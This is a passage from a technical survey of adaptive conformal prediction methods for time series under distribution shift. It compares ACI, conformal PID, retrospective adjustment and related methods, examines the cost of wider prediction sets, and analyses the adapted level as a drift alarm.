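If all scores lie between $-b$ and $b$, the threshold tracker's long-run miss rate is within $(b+\eta)/(\eta T)$ of the target, and the user does not need to know $b$. ACI is the special case in which the score is the rank of an error among past errors, and it needs no limit on the errors because ranks have a fixed range. The threshold tracker does need a limit, but unlike ACI it does not jump to infinite sets after a run of misses. If a model breaks and all its errors jump to size 10 while the threshold is 1.6, the tracker reaches 10 after about ten misses.

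That figure uses the step size that Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend, a tenth of the largest recent score. In the running example, the largest recent error is about 3, so the step is 0.3. The threshold has to rise from 1.645 to 2.14, which takes only 1.6 excess misses.

Conformal PID control adds two parts to the tracker. The name comes from proportional-integral-derivative controllers, the standard feedback devices of engineering. The full update is

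$$q_{t+1} = \hat q_{t+1} + r_t\!\left(\sum_{i=1}^{t}(\text{err}_i-\alpha)\right).$$

The function $r_t$ turns the running total of excess misses into a correction that is moderate for small totals and extreme for large ones. This correction ensures long-run coverage even when the scores have no upper limit. The term $\hat q_{t+1}$ comes from a scorecaster, a second model trained on past scores to predict the next threshold. The coverage theorem holds for any scorecaster whose output stays within the range of the scores, even if its predictions are poor.

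Angelopoulos and colleagues tested conformal PID on four-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California. The base forecast was the ensemble that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used in official communications. During ten weeks of the winter wave of 2020–21, the ensemble's 80% intervals missed eight times because it kept predicting too few deaths. Conformal PID missed three times. Its scorecaster used past forecasts, cases and deaths from all 50 states, so it could learn from the same mistake in other states. The scorecaster then contains the correction for a systematic fault in the forecast, and an operator can find it by comparing the predicted thresholds with those from before the wave.

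### Recomputing the old errors

The methods so far leave past errors as they were when the model made them. Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, recompute them. After each outcome, their method refits a regression on the latest 250 cases and asks how large the error on each old case would be if the current model had not seen that case. For kernel ridge regression and similar models, a shortcut avoids hundreds of refits:

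$$R_i = \left|\frac{Y_i-\hat f(X_i)}{1-S_{ii}}\right|,$$

where $S_{ii}$ is the weight of outcome $i$ in its own fitted value. The interval uses these errors, and ACI or one of its successors still sets the level. Long-run coverage follows from whichever rule sets the level.

Jun and Ohn define recovery time as the number of steps that the coverage probability needs to return to its nominal level after a change. Coverage approaches that level gradually, so the definition needs a tolerance to be usable. They report no recovery times; the gains they measure are in coverage and interval width. In a simulation of 1,000 steps, the regression coefficients changed after step 250. With ordinary stored errors and ACI, kernel ridge regression covered 95.5% of outcomes with an average width of 4.13. Retrospective adjustment brought coverage to 90.5%, close to the 90% target, and reduced the average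 width by 30%, to 2.89. In a second, nonlinear simulation, it reduced the width by 19%.

On real data, including AIG's share price around the September 2008 crash, coverage stayed nearly constant with retrospective adjustment, while the comparison methods' coverage dropped sharply at the shifts and recovered slowly. The recomputation replaces the old errors, so an operator who wants to know how wrong the model was at the time has to log each error before the next update.

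### Switching between models

Multi-model methods keep a collection of trained models and choose among them as conditions change. In *Enhanced Multi-model Online Conformal Prediction* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026), each model has a weight and its own adapted level. At each step the method draws a small group of models at random, favouring those with high weights, and uses one of them to build the prediction set. It then updates the levels with SF-OGD and lowers the weights according to pinball loss. If drift hurts some models more than others, the weights shift towards the less affected models and the levels may move little, but if all models get worse together, the relative weights barely change and the drift shows in the levels.

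Hajihashemi and Shen tested eight image classifiers on artificially distorted pictures. On a data set with 20 classes, their method produced prediction sets of about 17.9 classes, which contained the right class 89.2% to 89.8% of the time. A random set of 18 of the 20 classes would contain it 90% of the time, so these prediction sets carry almost no information. On a harder data set with 200 classes, their prediction sets had between 165 and 169 classes, compared with 171 for an earlier multi-model method, but coverage was also lower, at 87.5% to 89.0% compared with 89.6%. The clearer gain was in computing time, which fell by more than half in the fastest 20-class configuration.

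### The methods compared

| Method | Quantity that moves | Guarantee | Trace left by drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACI | Nominal level | Long-run coverage, whatever the data | Level |
| AgACI | Weights on step sizes, separate for each interval end | None proved for coverage | Weights and interval ends |
| DtACI | Several levels and their weights | Average distance to the ideal level; long-run coverage only if its parameters decay | Combined level and average step size |
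| Decaying steps | Level or threshold, in shrinking steps | Long-run coverage at a slower rate | More excess misses the later the drift comes |
| SF-OGD | Interval half-width | Long-run coverage and low regret, for bounded errors | Half-width |
| SAOCP | Half-width and weights on experts | Low regret for all period lengths; coverage if the weights change smoothly | Half-width and weight on young experts |
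| Threshold tracking | Score threshold | Long-run coverage for bounded scores | Threshold |
| Conformal PID | Threshold, total of excess misses, forecast of scores | Long-run coverage with any bounded scorecaster | Scorecaster's predictions |
| Retrospective adjustment | Stored errors, model and level | Same long-run coverage as the rule that sets the level | Changes in the refitted model and its errors |
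| Multi-model switching | Weights on models, one level per model | Aims at long-run coverage; 87.5% to 89.8% in tests with a 90% target | Weights if models differ, levels if all get worse |

### Where the rankings disagree

Susmann and colleagues compared four of these methods on a stream whose standard deviation rises from 0.2 to 0.7 halfway through. They left out plain ACI because they saw no clear way to set its step size. Jun and Ohn simulated the same four methods and ACI. The table shows one illustrative run from Susmann and colleagues and averages over 50 runs of Jun and Ohn's linear simulation, all with a 90% target. Path length is the sum of the absolute changes in width from one interval to the next, so a high value means unstable intervals.

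| Update rule | Variance shift: coverage, path length | Coefficient shift, ordinary errors: coverage, width | Coefficient shift, recomputed errors: coverage, width |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACI | not tested | 95.5%, 4.13 | 90.5%, 2.89 |
| AgACI | 87.0%, 28.7 | 95.2%, 4.16 | 90.5%, 2.94 |
| DtACI | 88.0%, 40.1 | 95.2%, 4.16 | 90.4%, 2.92 |
| SF-OGD | 85.0%, 13.2 | 94.6%, 3.76 | 90.2%, 2.72 |
| SAOCP | 84.2%, 51.1 | 94.5%, 3.87 | 91.3%, 3.04 |

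Under the variance shift, SF-OGD and SAOCP cover too little, in the repeated runs as well. They also have lower strongly adaptive regret there, so the ranking of methods depends on the measure. Bhatnagar and colleagues found that both methods gave better local coverage and smaller sets than their predecessors on real forecasting and image tasks. In Susmann and colleagues' case study of influenza forecasts, SF-OGD came closest to the target coverage.

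The simulation's setup explains part of the conflict. Susmann and colleagues estimated $D$, the largest possible error, from the first 50 observations. With a standard deviation of 0.2, this gives roughly 0.5, but after the shift a 90% interval needs a half-width of 1.15. The simulation therefore tests what happens when $D$ is far too small. This is a realistic mistake because nobody can estimate $D$ from data that have not arrived.

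In Jun and Ohn's simulation, the choice of update rule changes the interval width by at most about 11% when the stored errors stay fixed, while recomputing the errors reduces the width by 21% to 30%. Their SF-OGD adjusts the nominal level with $\gamma = 0.005$, so its effective step falls to about 0.0006 by the end of the stream. SF-OGD with recomputed errors still has the narrowest intervals, even though the level hardly moves. Nearly all of its correction comes from the refitted model and its errors.

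### Speed and the coverage record

Faster adaptation shortens the visible loss of coverage. Under ACI, the 30% growth in errors produces 67.5 excess misses at a step size $\gamma$ of 0.001, 13.5 at 0.005 and 2.1 at 0.032. Without drift, the running total of excess misses fluctuates with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.045/\gamma}$, or 6.7, 3.0 and 1.2 at these step sizes. Larger steps reduce the noise, but they reduce the signal more, so the excess falls from ten standard deviations to 4.5 and then to fewer than two. At a step size of 0.032, an operator who sees only hits and misses can hardly tell the decline from chance.

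The Californian forecasts show the same effect on real data. If weeks were independent, an 80% interval would miss eight or more times in about one in 13,000 ten-week stretches, and three or more times in about a third of them. The base forecaster's record is therefore alarming, but after correction it looks ordinary. These odds only indicate the size of the contrast, because Angelopoulos and colleagues chose this stretch for the ensemble's failure in it, and errors in overlapping four-week forecasts are not independent.

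The rule has exceptions. SAOCP changed its widths the most under the variance shift and still had the lowest coverage, so frequent adjustment alone does not hide drift. Slow adaptation can also leave a misleading coverage record. In Jun and Ohn's simulation with ordinary stored errors, coverage was above 90% because large errors from just after the change kept the intervals too wide.

Coverage can be steady whether or not the model has become worse. With retrospective adjustment, the regression learns the new relation, and in the simulations its intervals soon narrow again. A threshold tracker around a fixed model can show equally steady coverage, but in the running example its intervals stay 30% wider as long as the errors stay 30% larger.

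## The price of restored coverage: larger prediction sets

When a fixed model's errors grow, its intervals have to widen in the same proportion to keep their coverage. ACI widens them by lowering the adapted level, which selects a larger error from the sorted calibration scores. In the running example, lowering the level from 0.10 to 0.05 increases the half-width from 1.645 to 1.960.

The table shows how far the level has to fall for larger increases in error and how many of 500 old scores would, on average, exceed the new half-width.

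| Standard deviation of new errors | Half-width for 90% coverage | Level that gives it on the old scores | Old scores beyond it, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.645 | 0.10 | 50 |
| 1.3 | 2.14 | 0.0325 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 2.47 | 0.014 | 7 |
| 2.0 | 3.29 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 4.93 | 0.0000008 | 0.0004 |

Each step changes the width more as the level approaches zero, because large errors are rare and lie far apart in the sorted list. With a step size of 0.005, one miss adds about 0.02 to the half-width at level 0.10, 0.06 at level 0.0325 and 0.67 at level 0.005.

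Wider intervals make up for only part of the model's decline. Hallberg Szabadváry (2024), in *Nothing Conformal about Adaptive Conformal Inference*, judges intervals by the Winkler score, for which lower is better. The score is the interval's width plus, after a miss, $2/\alpha$ times the distance from the outcome to the interval. With a 10% target miss rate, an outcome one unit outside the interval adds as much to the score as 20 units of width. In the running example, the average score is 4.13 before the drift. If the standard deviation rises to 1.3 and the interval stays the same, the average score worsens to 5.84. Widening the interval to ±2.14 restores coverage and lowers the score to 5.36, which recovers a little over a quarter of the loss.

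### When the old scores run out

If the errors double, the interval needs a half-width of 3.29, but only about 39% of samples of 500 old scores contain a score that large. The largest score lies between 2.8 and 3.7 in 80% of samples, so the width of the widest finite interval depends largely on chance.

Implementations handle very low levels differently. With the $n+1$ correction from split conformal prediction and 500 scores, the interval becomes infinite when the level falls below 1/501, or about 0.002. Gibbs and Candès leave out the correction, so their interval stops growing at the largest old score and becomes infinite only when the level falls below zero.

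Either way, infinite intervals have to make up for the misses of the finite ones. Suppose the old scores stay fixed and even the widest finite interval misses with a probability $m$ that is greater than $\alpha$. If a share $p$ of all intervals is infinite, the overall miss rate is at least $(1-p)m$. ACI holds that rate at $\alpha$ in the long run, so

$$p \ge 1 - \frac{\alpha}{m}.$$

If the largest old score is 3.2, the median for 500 scores, the widest finite interval misses 11% of outcomes when the standard deviation has risen to 2, and at least 9% of the intervals must be infinite. When the standard deviation has risen to 2.5, the widest finite interval misses 20% of outcomes and at least 50% of the intervals must be infinite. At 3, these figures are 29% and at least 65%. If every finite interval misses, $m = 1$ and the formula gives nine infinite intervals in ten, as with the completely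 broken model.

A user will probably ignore an infinite interval and work with the finite ones. When errors are three times as large, the finite intervals miss the true value at least 29% of the time, even though coverage over the whole stream is 90%.

Smaller changes can also produce infinite intervals if the step size is large. With 30% larger errors, the level has to stay near 0.0325. At a step size of 0.005, its standard deviation is about 0.011, so zero is about three standard deviations away. At a step size of 0.03, the standard deviation is 0.026, and ordinary runs of misses will often push the level below zero.

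A single infinite interval makes the average width infinite, so researchers need another summary. Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series*, either replace each infinite length with twice the largest residual or report the median. The choice can reverse the result. In their simulations with moderately to strongly autocorrelated noise, the median width fell as the step size grew, while the average with replaced lengths rose because infinite intervals became more frequent. A median stays the same even if nearly half of the intervals become infinite. Hallberg Szabadváry averages only the finite intervals and reports the share of infinite ones separately. AgACI replaces infinite bounds with a preset value before it averages its copies of ACI, so its logs contain no infinite intervals.

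### Classifiers and the full list of labels

A classifier's prediction set can grow only until it contains every label. Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives one image the probabilities 0.60, 0.20, 0.09, 0.05 and 0.02, and 0.008 to each of the other five. Each class's score is one minus its probability. If the quantile at level 0.10 is 0.85, the set contains the two classes with a probability of at least 0.15. If the quantile at level 0.03 is 0.96, the cutoff falls to 0.04 and the set contains four classes. If the level falls below zero, the set contains all ten.

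Hallberg Szabadváry measures the size of such sets by the observed excess, the average number of wrong labels they contain. Because this is an average, it can hide sets that contain every label. If 30% of the sets contain all ten labels and the rest contain two, the average size is 4.4 labels, which looks like moderate uncertainty but doesn't describe any of the sets.

With only two labels, such as "malignant" and "benign", a set containing both gives the user no information. If the method issues no empty sets, the share of two-label sets is exactly $1-\alpha/m$, where $m$ is now the error rate among single-label sets. Suppose the coverage target is 90% and the classifier can no longer tell hard cases from easy ones, so that its single-label sets are wrong as often as its best guesses. If that error rate is 10%, the method needs no two-label sets. At 15% it needs them for a third of cases,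 and at 20% for half. A clinic that refers every two-label case to a specialist would then refer half its patients, while reported coverage would still be 90%.

### The cost of adapting when nothing has changed

ACI also lengthens intervals slightly on stable data, because its miscoverage level keeps fluctuating. Lowering the level by one point lengthens the interval more than raising it by one point shortens it, so the fluctuations increase the average length even when the average level stays the same.

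Zaffran and colleagues calculate this cost for exchangeable scores whose quantiles the method knows exactly. Let $Q(p)$ be the score that a fraction $p$ of all scores do not exceed. An interval at level $\alpha_t$ has length $L = 2Q(1-\alpha_t)$, and the fixed-level interval has length $L_0 = 2Q(1-\alpha)$. To find how widely the level fluctuates, subtract $\alpha$ from both sides of the ACI update and square:

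$$(\alpha_{t+1}-\alpha)^2 = (\alpha_t-\alpha)^2 + 2\gamma(\alpha_t-\alpha)(\alpha-\text{err}_t) + \gamma^2(\alpha-\text{err}_t)^2 .$$

After ACI has run for a long time, the squared distance from $\alpha$ has the same average before and after an update, so the other two terms must average to zero together. Without drift, a miss has probability $\alpha_t$, and the middle term averages $-2\gamma$ times the variance of the level. The last term averages $\gamma^2\alpha(1-\alpha)$. The variance is therefore $\gamma\alpha(1-\alpha)/2$. A second-order Taylor expansion of $Q$ around $1-\alpha$ turns this variance into extra length:

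$$\mathbb{E}[L] - L_0 \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\gamma\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,Q''(1-\alpha).$$

The full proof also handles levels outside $[0, 1]$ and bounds the third and fourth moments, which leaves an error of order $\gamma^{3/2}$ at most. The second derivative $Q''(1-\alpha)$ is positive whenever the density of the scores is decreasing at the quantile, as it is for most common distributions.

For normal errors and a 10% target, the formula gives an increase of 0.26% at a step size of 0.005, 1.6% at 0.03 and 2.6% at 0.05. Zaffran and colleagues report 1.59% for a step size of 0.03 and a 1% target, but their formula gives that figure only at a 10% target. At 1%, it gives 8.9%. The theorem requires an upper limit on the scores. Without one, the average length would be infinite, because the level reaches zero with positive probability at any step size. The percentages for normal errors therefore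 assume a cutoff at some large value.

On stable data, adapting at ordinary step sizes makes the intervals only slightly larger, and when errors are correlated in time, it can even shorten them. Zaffran and colleagues simulated errors in which each value was 0.99 times the last plus noise. Over 500 forecasts, a fixed level covered 72.6% of outcomes, whereas ACI covered 90% at a step size of 0.01 and 92% at 0.05. In longer simulations with strong correlation, a positive step size gave shorter intervals on average than a step size of zero. As the correlation increased, the best step size first rose and then fell, because a steadier level works better when errors last longer.

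They also forecast French electricity prices for 2019 from the three preceding years. Prices had spiked to €800 per megawatt-hour in autumn 2016, compared with an average of about €40 in 2019. Because 2019 had few spikes, the fixed-level intervals covered too often. ACI narrowed them, and at both step sizes its intervals were the smallest among the methods with adequate coverage.

### The least possible cost

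*On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression* (Le Bars and Humbert, 2025) bounds how much longer a split conformal interval can be than the shortest interval an oracle could issue when the data are stable. The bound holds for finite samples.

No method can guarantee both short intervals and the target coverage under arbitrary drift. Srinivas (2025), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees*, compares online methods with the shortest single interval that covers 90% of the stream in hindsight. The outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and may be a model's errors. If the outcomes are exchangeable, a method can keep its intervals as short as this benchmark and fall below the target coverage only by a term of order $\sqrt{\log T/T}$.

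If the order is arbitrary, Srinivas's method keeps every interval within $\mu$ times the benchmark length, for any chosen $\mu$ above 3, but the number of misses can grow to the order of

$$\frac{\log(1/w)}{\log \mu}\,(\alpha T + 1),$$

where $w$ is the smallest width that matters to the user. The method keeps an interval until it has missed more than $\alpha T$ of the outcomes so far. It then takes the shortest interval that would have stayed within this allowance and stretches it by the factor $\mu$. Each replacement is longer by some factor, so the interval fills the whole range after about $\log(1/w)/\log\mu$ replacements. With $w = 0.001$, that ratio is 4.3 for $\mu = 5$ and 1.5 for $\mu = 100$, before a constant that the theorem leaves open.

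Srinivas proves that no method can do substantially better, and that any method with a useful guarantee for arbitrary data must make extra misses even on independent data. ACI and its relatives instead keep the miss rate at the target, but Srinivas shows that they cannot keep $\mu$ small.

A strict limit on misses makes prediction sets larger even when the data are independent and the method knows their distribution. Liu (2026), in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, requires that the number of misses after $t$ predictions be at most $\alpha t$, for every $t$. With a 10% target, the first nine sets must therefore contain every possible answer. ACI's guarantee is looser and allows up to 21 misses above the target in the running example. Liu measures how much larger the sets are in total than those of an oracle that covers each case with probability exactly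 90%.

The least possible extra size depends on when it is measured. If the expected total has to stay low at every point up to $T$, it grows like $T^{1/3}$. A rough calculation gives the same rate. The method has to keep about $b$ unused misses in reserve so that bad luck doesn't push it over the limit, and this adds set size proportional to $b$. To keep the reserve near that level, the method has to move the miss probability about $1/b$ away from the target. The extra size from these deviations grows with their square, so they add about $1/b^2$ per prediction, or $T/b^2$ in total. The sum $b + T/b^2$ is smallest when $b$ is of the order of $T^{1/3}$, and the sum is then of that order too.

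If only the expected total on a known end date matters, the method can use up its reserve as that date approaches, and the added set size is of order $\log T$. If an auditor picks the worst moment in hindsight, chance fluctuations raise this to order $\sqrt{T}$.

All three penalties become negligible per prediction. After a million predictions, $T^{1/3}$ is 100, while in the running example, 30% larger errors add about one unit of length to every interval, or about a million units in total. The theorem does not specify its constants and assumes sets of bounded size, but the gap is so wide that strict enforcement cannot plausibly explain why sets stay larger.

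### When the set has the wrong shape

Sometimes most of the extra width is unnecessary. Suppose the standard deviation of the errors stays at 1 but the forecasts become 2 units too low. An interval centred on the forecast now needs a half-width of 3.28 to cover 90% of outcomes, almost the same as if the errors had doubled. Adding 2 to each forecast would remove the bias and return the half-width to the original 1.645, but ACI can only scale the interval, so it roughly doubles the width instead.

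Tumu, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *AdaptNC*, reduce this waste by changing the nonconformity score along with the threshold. Their method, AdaptNC, runs DtACI to set the level and periodically redraws the shape of the prediction set:

1. It weights past errors by age, discounting old ones faster when DtACI favours large step sizes.
2. It estimates where the weighted errors are densest and draws the smallest convex shape around the densest 90%.
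3. It defines the new score by how far an outcome lies beyond the sides of that shape.
4. It restarts DtACI and replays recent data with the new score, because the old level may be badly wrong for the new shape.

Tumu and colleagues tested AdaptNC in three simulations of 6,000 steps each. In the first, a robot located itself indoors from the strength of Wi-Fi signals, which faded in ways its model did not account for. In the second, eight agents moved around a shared space and gradually began to react to each other from farther away. In the third, a multirotor drone's motors slowly lost power. The target coverage was 90%. The table gives the actual coverage and the average area of the sets that contained the outcome.

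| Simulation | AdaptNC | DtACI with a fixed shape | Split conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor localisation | 90.65%, area 30.79 | 91.97%, area 43.11 | 95.45%, area 100.41 |
| Moving agents | 90.00%, area 13.07 | 73.53%, area 18.22 | 5.98%, area 0.51 |
| Multirotor | 90.17%, area 0.05 | 89.65%, area 0.46 | 59.97%, area 0.21 |

DtACI's sets are 40% larger than AdaptNC's in the indoor test and about nine times as large for the multirotor, with similar coverage. Among the moving agents, they are 39% larger and still cover only 73.5% of outcomes. Tumu and colleagues attribute this shortfall to the fixed shape, but any shape covers the outcome if it is large enough, so the threshold must also have been too low. AdaptNC also depends on its replay step, without which its coverage for the multirotor falls to 79.6%. These results come from simulations, at least two of them single runs,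 so they show that a fixed shape can make sets much larger than necessary but don't establish how much larger they usually are.

A better shape also removes a sign of drift. In the example with biased forecasts, a method like AdaptNC would move the interval up by 2 and bring its width back to about 3.29. Coverage and width would look normal, although the forecasts would still be 2 units too low on average. An operator would have to compare the centre of the interval with the forecast to notice the bias.

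### What larger sets cost the people who use them

Larger sets lead to more work or more cautious decisions. Liu gives the example of a search system that returns a shortlist of documents for each query. A longer shortlist omits the right document less often, but someone or something has to process every entry. In Liu's other example, an inspector receives a list of possible faults for each part and prepares tools for all of them. These are illustrations, and Liu does not measure how longer lists affect people's speed or accuracy. For robots, Tumu and colleagues point out that larger prediction regions make control more conservative.

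The drawback of a wider prediction interval often appears when the interval crosses a threshold for action. Suppose a fruit grower heats an orchard whenever the forecast interval for the night includes temperatures below freezing. With a half-width of 4.2°C, the grower heats on nights with a forecast below 4.2°C. If the model's errors grow by 30% and the interval widens to match, the grower also heats on nights with a forecast between 4.2°C and 5.5°C. The extra heating is the right decision given how poor the forecasts have become, but the grower would use less fuel with a better model.

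ACI's wider intervals reflect the model's greater uncertainty, so they don't hide its degradation as long as they are finite and the level has had time to adjust. The grower then acts on the correct range, and ±2.14 describes the weaker model's error more accurately than the old ±1.645. But when infinite intervals make up for finite ones that miss too often, the width of a finite interval understates the error.

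Even when the width is right, someone can detect a decline from it only if they see it and know what it used to be. A manager who receives only a monthly coverage figure doesn't see the width. The grower sees it every evening but may not notice a slow change. A half-width that grows by 30% over 250 forecasts grows by about 0.1% per forecast, much less than it varies between easy and hard nights if the score takes difficulty into account.

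The width also does not identify the cause. Srinivas observes that without a guarantee on efficiency, a large set may mean that the model is uncertain or that the conformal method is inefficient on those data. A half-width of 3.29 could come from errors that have doubled in size or from a bias that is easy to correct. An operator who recorded the half-width of 1.645 when approving the model knows that it has doubled and can look for the reason, but a colleague who has only the current figure may assume that the outcome was always this hard to predict.

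## Reading the adapted level as a drift alarm

Coverage reports usually leave out the adapted level that ACI updates. The level's total fall divided by the step size equals the number of misses above target so far, by the telescoping identity behind the long-run guarantee. If the level started at 0.10 and now stands at 0.07, with a step size of 0.005, the stream has produced six more misses than the target allows, whether it has run for 200 outcomes or 20,000. At the same step size, a level that drops by 0.00005 per outcome means the miss rate is one percentage point above target.

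### How a permanent change becomes a small number

In the running example, the errors grow by 30% and stay at that level, but the calibration scores date from before the change. An interval frozen at its old width then keeps missing 20.6% of outcomes instead of 10%, about 11 extra misses per hundred, indefinitely. Under ACI, the extra misses stop once the level reaches its new ideal value of 0.0325.

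| Outcomes since the change | Excess misses, frozen interval | Excess misses, ACI |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 8 |
| 500 | 53 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 106 | 13.5 |
| 10,000 | 1,058 | 13.5 |

These are averages. After 10,000 outcomes, 13.5 excess misses raise the overall miss rate from 10% to 10.1%, which nobody would notice in a coverage report. But the adapted level is still at about a third of its starting value.

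Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, proves a version of this for the threshold tracker, a relative of ACI that adjusts the score threshold directly. If all scores rise permanently by $\delta$, the tracker produces $\delta/\eta$ extra misses in total, to within one miss, where $\eta$ is its step size. This total does not depend on the noise distribution or on how long the fault lasts. To check this, Atarmla ran pairs of trackers on the same random noise, one with the rise and one without. With $\eta = 0.05$ and rises of 0.5 to 3 standard deviations, the number of extra misses was exactly $\delta/\eta$ in every pair, ranging from 10 for the smallest rise to 60 for the largest.

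A steady climb in the scores produces excess misses at a constant rate rather than a fixed total. If the scores rise by $c$ per step, the miss rate settles at $\alpha + c/\eta$, however far the scores have already risen. In Atarmla's simulations, a climb of 0.001 per step raised the miss rate from 10% to 12%. This holds until $c$ reaches $\eta(1-\alpha)$, the most that the threshold can rise in one step. Beyond that, nearly every outcome misses. Atarmla's results hold only approximately for ACI's level, and only for small step sizes, because equal steps in the level do not change the width by equal amounts. The fall in the level still gives an exact count of excess misses for ACI as well.

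### The level when nothing changes

To use the level as an alarm, an operator has to know how far it wanders without drift. Suppose that the data are independent and stable and that the calibration quantiles are exact. An interval at level $\alpha_t$ then misses with probability $\alpha_t$, and the ACI update can be rearranged into

$$\alpha_{t+1}-\alpha=(1-\gamma)(\alpha_t-\alpha)+\gamma(\alpha_t-\text{err}_t).$$

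The last term averages zero, so the level follows a first-order autoregression, in which each value keeps a fixed fraction of the previous deviation, here $1-\gamma$, and adds fresh noise. Zaffran and colleagues prove that under these conditions the level has a stationary distribution. Its variance is $\gamma\alpha(1-\alpha)/2$, which was used earlier to calculate the loss from adapting to stable data.

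With $\gamma = 0.005$ and a 10% target, the adapted level has a variance of 0.000225 and a standard deviation of 0.015. Quality engineers conventionally set an alarm limit three standard deviations from the target, so the limit here is 0.055. The level reaches it after nine excess misses.

Successive levels are strongly correlated because each one differs only slightly from the one before. The correlation is 0.995 between neighbours, 0.61 between levels 100 outcomes apart and 0.37 at 200. As a result, 10,000 consecutive levels estimate the average level about as precisely as 25 independent ones would. Misses, by contrast, are negatively dependent, since a miss widens the next interval and makes another miss slightly less likely. Gibbs and Candès show that this dependence keeps the average miss rate at least as close to its target as independent misses would.

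### Why naive limits give the wrong false-alarm rate

With the alarm limit set three standard deviations below the mean level, a calculation using the level's actual steps gives about 27,000 outcomes between false alarms, or more than a century of daily trading data. Treating the levels as independent and normal would give only about 740, because a normal variable falls that far below its mean with probability 0.00135. False alarms are rarer than this for two reasons. Once the level slips under the limit, it stays there for about 20 outcomes on average, and the whole cluster of crossings counts as one alarm. Misses also become rarer as the level falls, which makes a deep fall less likely than the normal curve suggests.

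Another shortcut, estimating the standard deviation from the last 200 logged levels, errs in the opposite direction. The level does not have time to move through its full range over so short a stretch, so the estimate is about half the true value. A limit set at three of these estimated standard deviations would produce a false alarm roughly every 1,000 outcomes.

Sampling error in the calibration set can also make false alarms more frequent. With 500 calibration scores and a nominal miss rate of 10%, the true miss rate varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points, so about one sample in six gives a true rate above 11.3%. At 11.3%, the level settles near 0.087 even without drift, and the time between false alarms at the same limit drops to a few thousand outcomes. An operator with a calibration sample of this size should centre the limit on the level's average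 over a long stable period rather than on the target.

Correlated errors, such as those of overlapping forecasts, would change the false-alarm rate again. No simple formula covers them, but simulation can be used instead. *Partially-Observable Sequential Change-Point Detection for Autocorrelated Data via Upper Confidence Region* (2024) shows the usual procedure, though for a different kind of monitoring. It simulates 50,000 streams without a change and searches for the limit at which the first false alarm comes after 200 steps on average. An operator of ACI could do the same with stable data that resemble the real stream.

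### Coverage over a window

Many operators will prefer to watch coverage over a recent window of $L$ outcomes, where the excess miss rate is the fall in the level divided by $\gamma L$. Since the level stays within a narrow range when nothing changes, the miss rate over a long window fluctuates less than it would if misses were independent. Its standard deviation is

$$\sigma_L=\frac{\sqrt{\gamma\alpha(1-\alpha)\big(1-(1-\gamma)^L\big)}}{\gamma L},$$

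which shrinks like $1/L$ for long windows, whereas the usual binomial formula $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/L}$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{L}$. For 500 outcomes and $\gamma = 0.005$, the correct figure is 0.8 percentage points and the binomial one is 1.3.

Atarmla derives this law for the threshold tracker and tests how much using the wrong formula weakens drift detection. Two detectors monitored the miss rate of the same simulated streams over windows of 800 outcomes. One used the binomial formula and raised an alarm above 13.2%, while the other used the correct formula and raised an alarm above 12%. Neither gave a false alarm in 40 runs. When a slow drift raised the miss rate by 1.6 percentage points, the correct detector caught it in every run and the binomial one in 12% of runs. At 1.2 points, the correct detector still caught it in every run and the binomial one in none. Forty runs without a false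 alarm are compatible with a false-alarm probability of up to 9% per run, so the two detectors may have had different false-alarm rates. The simulations also satisfied all of the theory's assumptions.

The same distinction applies to the share-price experiment of Gibbs and Candès, in which ACI's 500-day coverage stayed within the range of random sequences with independent misses. Although this is good evidence that coverage held up, it is weak evidence that nothing had changed. If errors grew by 30% within one window, they would cause at most about 13.5 excess misses, lowering local coverage by up to 2.7 points. The coverage curve would stay inside the random range because that drop is two standard deviations by the binomial formula, even though it is more than three by the correct formula for stable data.

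### How long the alarm takes

After the errors grow by 30%, the level at first falls by about 0.0005 per outcome, then more slowly as the interval widens and the miss rate returns towards 10%. Gibbs and Candès analyse this average path for a miss rate that is a piecewise linear function of the level, with one bend. In that case, the remaining distance to the ideal level shrinks by the same proportion with each outcome. With normal errors, the relationship between miss rate and level is slightly curved, but the result is similar. The level covers half the distance in about 85 outcomes and crosses the limit of 0.055 after about 130.

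Chance can easily halve or double that delay, because a few early misses in a row trigger the alarm sooner and a run of hits postpones it.

Larger steps reduce the delay by making the level fall faster, but they also increase the level's random fluctuations, so the limit has to be lower, which adds delay.

| Step size | Three-sigma limit | Excess misses needed | Outcomes until the average path crosses |
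|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.080 | 20 | 220 |
| 0.002 | 0.072 | 14 | 170 |
| 0.005 | 0.055 | 9 | 130 |
| 0.010 | 0.036 | 6 | 160 |
| 0.020 | 0.010 | 4.5 | never |
| 0.030 | below zero | 3.7 | never |

The delay is shortest at step sizes of about 0.005 to 0.007. At step sizes above 0.011, the average path settles at 0.0325 without reaching the limit, so only random fluctuations can set off the alarm. Above 0.025, the limit is negative, so the alarm could sound only when ACI is already issuing the set of all possible answers. The limits in the table have different false-alarm rates. The level moves more slowly at small step sizes, so false alarms are further apart, roughly in proportion to $1/\gamma$.

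These delays assume that each outcome arrives before the next prediction. If outcomes come 30 steps late, the alarm comes at least 30 steps later. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* simulates abrupt changes of this kind, with 800 stable errors, 800 errors whose standard deviation is 1.5 to 8 times as large, and then 800 stable errors again. It uses these simulations to study how the method adapts, not how soon an operator could detect the change.

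The calculations also assume that the old calibration scores stay in use. In their later paper on DtACI, Gibbs and Candès criticise this practice because a fixed set of old scores makes the ideal level swing widely and harder to track, which is a drawback for coverage. But a drift alarm relies on those swings, so refreshing the scores removes part of its signal. This is one of several ways the level can miss drift.

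The same paper discusses Bastani and colleagues' objection that ACI may reach its coverage by swinging above and below the ideal level without learning it. A single reading is therefore a poor measure of how much the model has declined. In the running example, the level settles at 0.048 if errors grow by 20% and at 0.0325 if they grow by 30%, but it fluctuates around these values with a standard deviation of 0.011 to 0.012. Averaging over 1,000 outcomes reduces the standard deviation to about 0.006, which is enough to tell the two cases apart.

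### The published trajectories

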